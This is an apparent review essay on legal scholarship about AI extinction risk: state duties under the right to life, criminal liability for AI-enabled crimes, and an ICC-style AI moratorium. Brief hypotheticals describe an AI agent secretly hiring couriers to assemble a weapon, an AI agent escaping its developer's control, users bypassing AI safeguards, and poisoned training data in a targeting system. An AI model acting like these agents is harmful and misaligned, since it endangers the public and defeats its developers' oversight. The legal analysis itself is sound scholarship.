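*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, argues that states already have an international duty to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. The main steps are:

1. AI might cause human extinction. Experts do not agree on the probability, but generally accept that it is not zero.
2. Under the precautionary principle, states should not postpone preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty if delay may have irreversible consequences.
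3. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law.
4. The right to life requires states to take active steps to protect people.
5. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

A probability merely above zero is too weak a starting point, because opponents of the Large Hadron Collider could have said the same about black holes. The German court in that case asked for a coherent account of how the disaster might happen. That kind of standard is easier to meet for AI, since many researchers in the field take the danger seriously. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Their answers are opinions rather than measurements of the risk.

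The legal status of the precautionary principle is also disputed. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a "trend" towards making it part of customary law. States that reject the principle could still accept a narrower version of the argument, because the established duty to prevent significant cross-border harm already covers grave but unlikely dangers.

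Alexander and Simon (2026) assert in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that states must protect humans from AI "as individuals, as members of communities, and as a species". They cite *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), in which a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot him and killed his father. The European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life requires the police to act if they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified individual or individuals, but found that the police had not failed in that duty. The case supports a duty to protect particular people, but the court did not mention a duty to protect the species.

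The same court later extended this duty. In 2004, it found Turkey responsible for the deaths of 39 people who lived near a rubbish tip in Istanbul where methane exploded, two years after an expert report had warned the authorities. Nobody could have said which residents would die, but the state had to protect all of them. The court has also accepted that a state may have to protect society in general when it lets dangerous prisoners out on leave, where any passer-by might become the victim.

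Given these cases, it seems reasonable to extend the duty to everyone. Each of the eight billion people in the near miss has a right to life, and it would be odd if the state's duty to a person disappeared because other people were in the same danger. The extension does not need a right belonging to the species. Each state would owe the duty to people within its jurisdiction, but if the United States protected Americans from extinction, it would protect everybody else as well. A right of the species would add something only for generations that extinction would prevent from existing, and the cases about policing and rubbish tips did not concern them.

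*Osman* requires an immediate risk, which is harder to show for a system that nobody has built yet. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, takes a broader view. In 2018 it wrote that the right to life extends to reasonably foreseeable threats, and that a state may violate it even if nobody dies. This interpretation is the strongest support for applying the right to the near miss, although the committee's interpretations do not bind states.

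Enforcement is weakest in the United States and China, where it would matter most because most of the leading AI developers are there. The United States has ratified the covenant but does not allow individuals to bring complaints against it to the committee, and China has signed but not ratified it. A duty based on general principles of law could bind both countries, but the International Court of Justice could not hear a case against either without that country's consent.

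The duty would also leave states a wide choice of measures. The American government might argue that transparency laws and voluntary commitments are enough, or that delaying AI would also delay new medicines that could save lives. Extinction, unlike a delay, would be irreversible, which is a good reason for precaution, but deaths during the delay would be irreversible too. The argument shows convincingly that a state may not ignore the risk, but not which AI systems it must prohibit.

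### Criminal liability for what AI systems do

Several proposals would use criminal law against people who build or use dangerous AI. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers an AI agent that commits a crime by hiring people through online job platforms. For example, an agent might hire a dozen couriers to deliver one harmless-looking ingredient of a weapon each. The couriers may know nothing of the plan, the user may have asked for something lawful, and the law does not treat the agent as a person who can have criminal intent. The paper calls the result a "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

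To close the gap, the paper proposes making users and hired workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, and punishing people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. An offence based on risk could cover near misses.

Such an offence would have to specify what the developer did wrong. The European Union already classifies the most advanced general-purpose models as posing systemic risk and allows companies to sell them. If creating a systemic risk were a crime, every company with a model in that category would be guilty. A legislature could instead punish a developer whose AI agent escapes its control, or one that releases a model without required safeguards. Either offence would be easier to apply, but a developer that complied with every required safeguard could still create a risk of extinction.

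In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) works with crimes that already exist and asks which humans are responsible for them. "Modes of liability" are the ways a person can be legally responsible for an international crime, such as committing it, instigating it, assisting it or failing to control subordinates. Coco rejects punishing AI systems, which have no guilty mind and cannot meaningfully experience punishment.

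In one of Coco's examples, an official intentionally causes deaths by corrupting the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals for military targets. In another, a general uses an autonomous weapon in a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for combatants before, and the weapon destroys a school. Intent is much harder to prove in the second case because the general accepted a risk without wanting the result. He might escape conviction because the Rome Statute usually requires virtual certainty that the harm would occur. If many programmers, managers and commanders had contributed to the system, it would also be difficult to decide which of them to charge.

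All four of Coco's examples have victims: people killed in air strikes, attacked by mobs or detained because of their ethnicity. A better rule about who is responsible for their suffering would not create an offence where nobody has suffered. Coco limits his article to individual criminal responsibility and notes that other branches of international law may be better suited to collective or systemic harms. No mode of liability could apply to the developer in the near miss unless the developer had committed, attempted or contributed to an international crime, so a new offence such as postericide would have to be created first.

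### A moratorium with penalties

A treaty limiting AI development could define the prohibited conduct much more precisely. Pearce's 2025 blog post *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* discusses proposals to limit developers' computing power, the size of their data centres or the size of individual training runs. He argues that anyone designing such a treaty should study the International Criminal Court, because private companies are likely to do most AI development and the court is the leading example of a body that enforces international obligations against individuals.

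Pearce recommends borrowing the principle of complementarity, under which the International Criminal Court acts only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. An AI treaty could likewise leave most cases to national regulators and provide an international authority to step in where they failed. He also points to the Rome Statute's rules on cooperation between states, since a company might have its headquarters in one country, its engineers in another and its computers in a third. Without international oversight, it could do forbidden work where the rules were lax and sell the results elsewhere.

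He concedes that the analogy has limits. The court tries natural persons, whereas an AI treaty would mostly need to regulate companies. Exceeding a computing limit may also seem far less wicked than genocide, and governments are unlikely to give an international criminal court power over AI development. He therefore suggests that companies face some penalty similar to the fines in the AI Act, not necessarily a criminal trial.

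Pearce does not develop the proposal's main advantage, which is that a computing limit would be measurable, like the alcohol limit for drivers. A regulator would not need to estimate the chance of extinction or identify a victim. But the limit would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, especially as engineers learn to build more capable systems with less computing power. Governments would have to keep adjusting it.

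The International Criminal Court's record of getting states to cooperate is discouraging. In 2015, South Africa let the Sudanese president Omar al-Bashir leave the country although it was obliged to arrest him under the court's warrants. An AI treaty would likewise depend on the cooperation of the country where the computers were. Complementarity, which would make the international authority wait for a national one to fail, could also take too long, since a training run might finish within months. Inspectors would therefore need the power to stop the run before any argument about penalties.
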